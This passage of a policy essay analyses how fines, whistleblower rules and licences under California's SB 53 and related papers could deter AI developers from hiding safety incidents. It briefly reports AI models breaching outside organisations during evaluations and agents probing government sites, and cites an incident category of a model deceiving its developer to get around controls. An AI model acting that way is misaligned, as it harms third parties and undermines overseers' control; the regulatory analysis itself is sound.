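The laws keep some other reports confidential. California exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use and employees' warnings from its public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish only anonymised totals for the incidents it has reviewed. Confidentiality makes secret deals harder to enforce, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the state acted on what it received.

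SB 53 also bars a developer from making or enforcing a contract that stops staff who work on these risks from reporting a serious danger to the Attorney General or federal authorities. A promise to stay silent about such a danger in return for payment is therefore unenforceable, which is the condition Baliga and Brusco needed for honest reporting. The law shifts the burden of proof to the developer once an employee has shown that a report contributed to a dismissal.

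However, legislators removed contractors from the protection, according to the California State Assembly. An external evaluator under contract may know as much as an employee but can't rely on the same clause. The law also gives employees no share of the penalty, and even a tenth of a $1 million fine would be a small reward for risking a career. Courts can award attorney's fees to those who win a case, which reduces the cost of reporting but doesn't make it profitable.

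### When the state might not collect

Unlike a charity, a government has interests besides collecting the fine, such as jobs, tax revenue and access to the AI model, and might let a developer off to protect those interests. If developers expect the Commission to drop half the cases it could win, the expected fine in the example falls from 60 million to 30 million, and lying becomes profitable.

The authorities have more reason to waive a penalty when it hurts the public as well as the developer. Suppose they could withdraw an AI model from the market, which would cost the developer 800 million and the model's users 300 million. With a 10% chance of discovery, the developer's expected loss of 80 million would deter a lie worth 50 million. But after the lie was discovered and the developer had made the model safe, both sides would gain by settling for a fine of 100 million instead. A developer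 that foresees this settlement expects to pay only 10 million for lying, so the penalty no longer deters it.

The state is in the same position here as the seller in the cancelled-sale example. A cash fine is more credible because collecting it wastes nothing. Letting someone else sue if the Attorney General declined would help, but SB 53 doesn't allow it. On appeal, the Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine under Article 101, but it can also increase it, so appealing is risky for the developer.

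SB 53 also does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A developer and a federal agency could therefore sign a contract that removes one of the developer's duties under SB 53, without California's consent.

A developer's change to its own policy is not a waiver of a fine. In February 2026, Anthropic issued a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Semafor reported that the company had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. The pledge was voluntary and Anthropic could withdraw it without anyone else's agreement, so no authority had a fine to waive.

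The remedy for waivers is to limit the state's discretion after a violation. To prevent unilateral changes, someone outside the company would need a right to object or to collect money before the change took effect, and SB 53 gives nobody that right. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it may weaken the framework to any degree if the new version still covers the required topics.

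The fine for breaking the framework could encourage weaker promises. A developer that promises to stop training above a certain risk level owes up to $1 million if it continues, while one that promises only to "consider" stopping probably owes nothing. This effect is unlikely to matter much while the fine is so small, but it would grow if legislators raised the cap without also setting minimum commitments.

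### Two late disclosures

Two cases from 2026, both while California's law was in force, suggest what a fine for late reporting might change. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its AI models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. In September, the Associated Press reported OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had probed US government sites over the summer.

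A larger fine makes no difference to an incident that the developer doesn't have to report. SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of an AI model, causing death or injury.
4. An AI model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

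Unauthorised access to another organisation's computers doesn't fit any of the four incident categories if nobody is hurt, the damage is limited and the AI model has not deceived its developer. The California State Assembly notes that amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. To get developers to report near misses, legislators would have to change the definition of these incidents before changing the fine. Illinois uses the same four categories.

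The time limit also starts later than the incident. California counts 15 days from discovery, and Illinois counts 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief. A developer that first learned in July of an April breach could meet either limit and still report three months after the breach. A heavy fine that depends on discovery may also discourage developers from looking for incidents, like the evaluator who avoids running the decisive test. Requiring developers to search their records of past tests at fixed intervals would reduce this problem.

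If the incidents had qualified, California's emergency office would have learned of them sooner, but the public might not have, because the reports are confidential. A fine would therefore have affected the state's ability to respond more than when the public found out.

### A licence that rewards good evidence

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, propose a way to keep unsafe AI models off the market without waiting to discover a lie. A developer, which they call a provider, pays an entry fee and chooses a licence from a menu. The regulator then tests its AI model, and the licence sets what the provider can earn for each possible result, up to a cap. The menu has to meet two conditions:

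1. A provider that breaks the rules expects to earn no more than the entry fee from any licence, so it stays out.
2. A provider that follows the rules expects to earn more than the fee from at least one licence, so it enters.

In one experiment, the provider pays a fee of 15 to enter and its payout is capped at 250. A simple licence would pay 250 if the provider's AI model passes a test and nothing if it fails. A non-compliant provider with at most a 6% chance of passing expects a payout of at most 15, which is no more than the fee, so it has no reason to enter. A compliant provider with a 60% chance expects 150. The provider bears the risk of proving that its model is good enough, because it loses the fee if the model fails.

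Each provider has a probability distribution over possible test results. The paper's main theorem is that a regulator can enforce a rule with a suitable menu if and only if the distributions that break the rule form a *credal set*, meaning a closed and convex set. Convex means that any mixture of two forbidden distributions is also forbidden.

Suppose a regulator requires an AI model to refuse more than 85% of dangerous requests in each of two fields, biology and cybersecurity. One model refuses 80% in biology and 100% in cybersecurity, and another does the reverse, so both break the rule. A provider that sends each request to one of the two at random refuses 90% in each field and complies.

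No menu can treat these three cases correctly. A provider's expected earnings from a licence are an average over test results, so the mixture's expected earnings are the average of what the two AI models would earn. If neither model can recover the fee, the mixture can't either. A provider with a single AI model that refuses 90% in both fields produces the same test results as the mixture, so the menu excludes that provider too.

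The converse holds because a flat boundary separates any closed and convex set of forbidden distributions from any given compliant distribution. The regulator can use that boundary to design a licence that pays more on the compliant side, then scale the payments to fit between zero and the cap.

This result is a problem for safety rules, which are often checklists. Singh and colleagues suggest two solutions, both with drawbacks. The regulator can also forbid all the mixtures, which in the example means excluding every provider whose two refusal rates average 92.5% or less. Or it can replace the checklist with a weighted average. If the average had to exceed 85%, an AI model that refused every cybersecurity request but only 75% of biology requests would pass. For a catastrophic risk, the first, stricter rule seems better.

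The experiments support the theorem in simple settings. In one, a provider mixed three forbidden distributions and got past a regulator that tested against each separately, but not past one that tested against every mixture. In another, two AI models classified photographs of birds as land birds or water birds. The non-compliant model relied on the background and never recovered the fee of 15, while the compliant model's licence reached the cap. However, the regulator had built its definition of bad behaviour from the non-compliant model itself, and a real regulator would rarely have such a good description.

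The framework assumes that the parties neither collude nor renegotiate. It has one provider and one regulator, with no intermediary to bribe. If an outside evaluator supplied the test results, a non-compliant provider would be willing to pay a bribe of up to 235 for results that earned it the full 250, and a higher cap would raise that amount. The regulator would also have to carry out the licence as written, even if the only provider of a useful AI model had an unlucky test result and asked for better terms.

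Singh and colleagues mention a version with penalties, in which the provider starts with a credit and pays a fine that depends on the evidence. The expected fine for a non-compliant provider must be at least as large as the credit. If the credit is an early release worth $50 million and fines are capped at $1 million, no test could make the expected fine large enough.

### Perfect enforcement

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) asks how much companies would spend on safety if they cared only about profit. One company provides an AI model to several competing firms, which lose money when the model causes accidents. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety and then bargains with each firm over the price of access. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

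Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each wants lower costs than its rivals. The provider may invest too little because of a version of the hold-up problem: it pays for the improvement but has to share the gain when it bargains over the price. A legal minimum for safety doesn't reduce total investment and can raise it, but a very strict one may drive the provider out of the market.

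These results about regulation assume perfect enforcement. Tsoy supposes that a well-designed audit with large enough fines exists, costs the regulator a fixed amount and has no other effect on investment. He lists this assumption as a limitation. It removes the reporting problem, because nobody can gain by falsely claiming to have met the standard.

Under the real caps on fines, the minimum might have little effect. If meeting it costs a provider 50 million more than it would otherwise spend, and an audit exposes a false claim one time in ten, the fine again has to be 500 million to deter a false report. With a smaller fine, a provider that cares only about profit would invest less than the minimum and report that it had met it.

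In Tsoy's framework, the companies bargain over access fees, but they can't collude with an auditor over a report or renegotiate a fine. The finding that strict rules can drive a provider away suggests why a state might agree to relax them, since a provider that could credibly threaten to leave would be well placed to ask for a waiver. The analysis also excludes catastrophic risks and deals with smaller failures, such as bad legal advice from a travel agency's chatbot. Firms notice those failures because they lose money on them, but the harm from a concealed dangerous capability may fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the developer.
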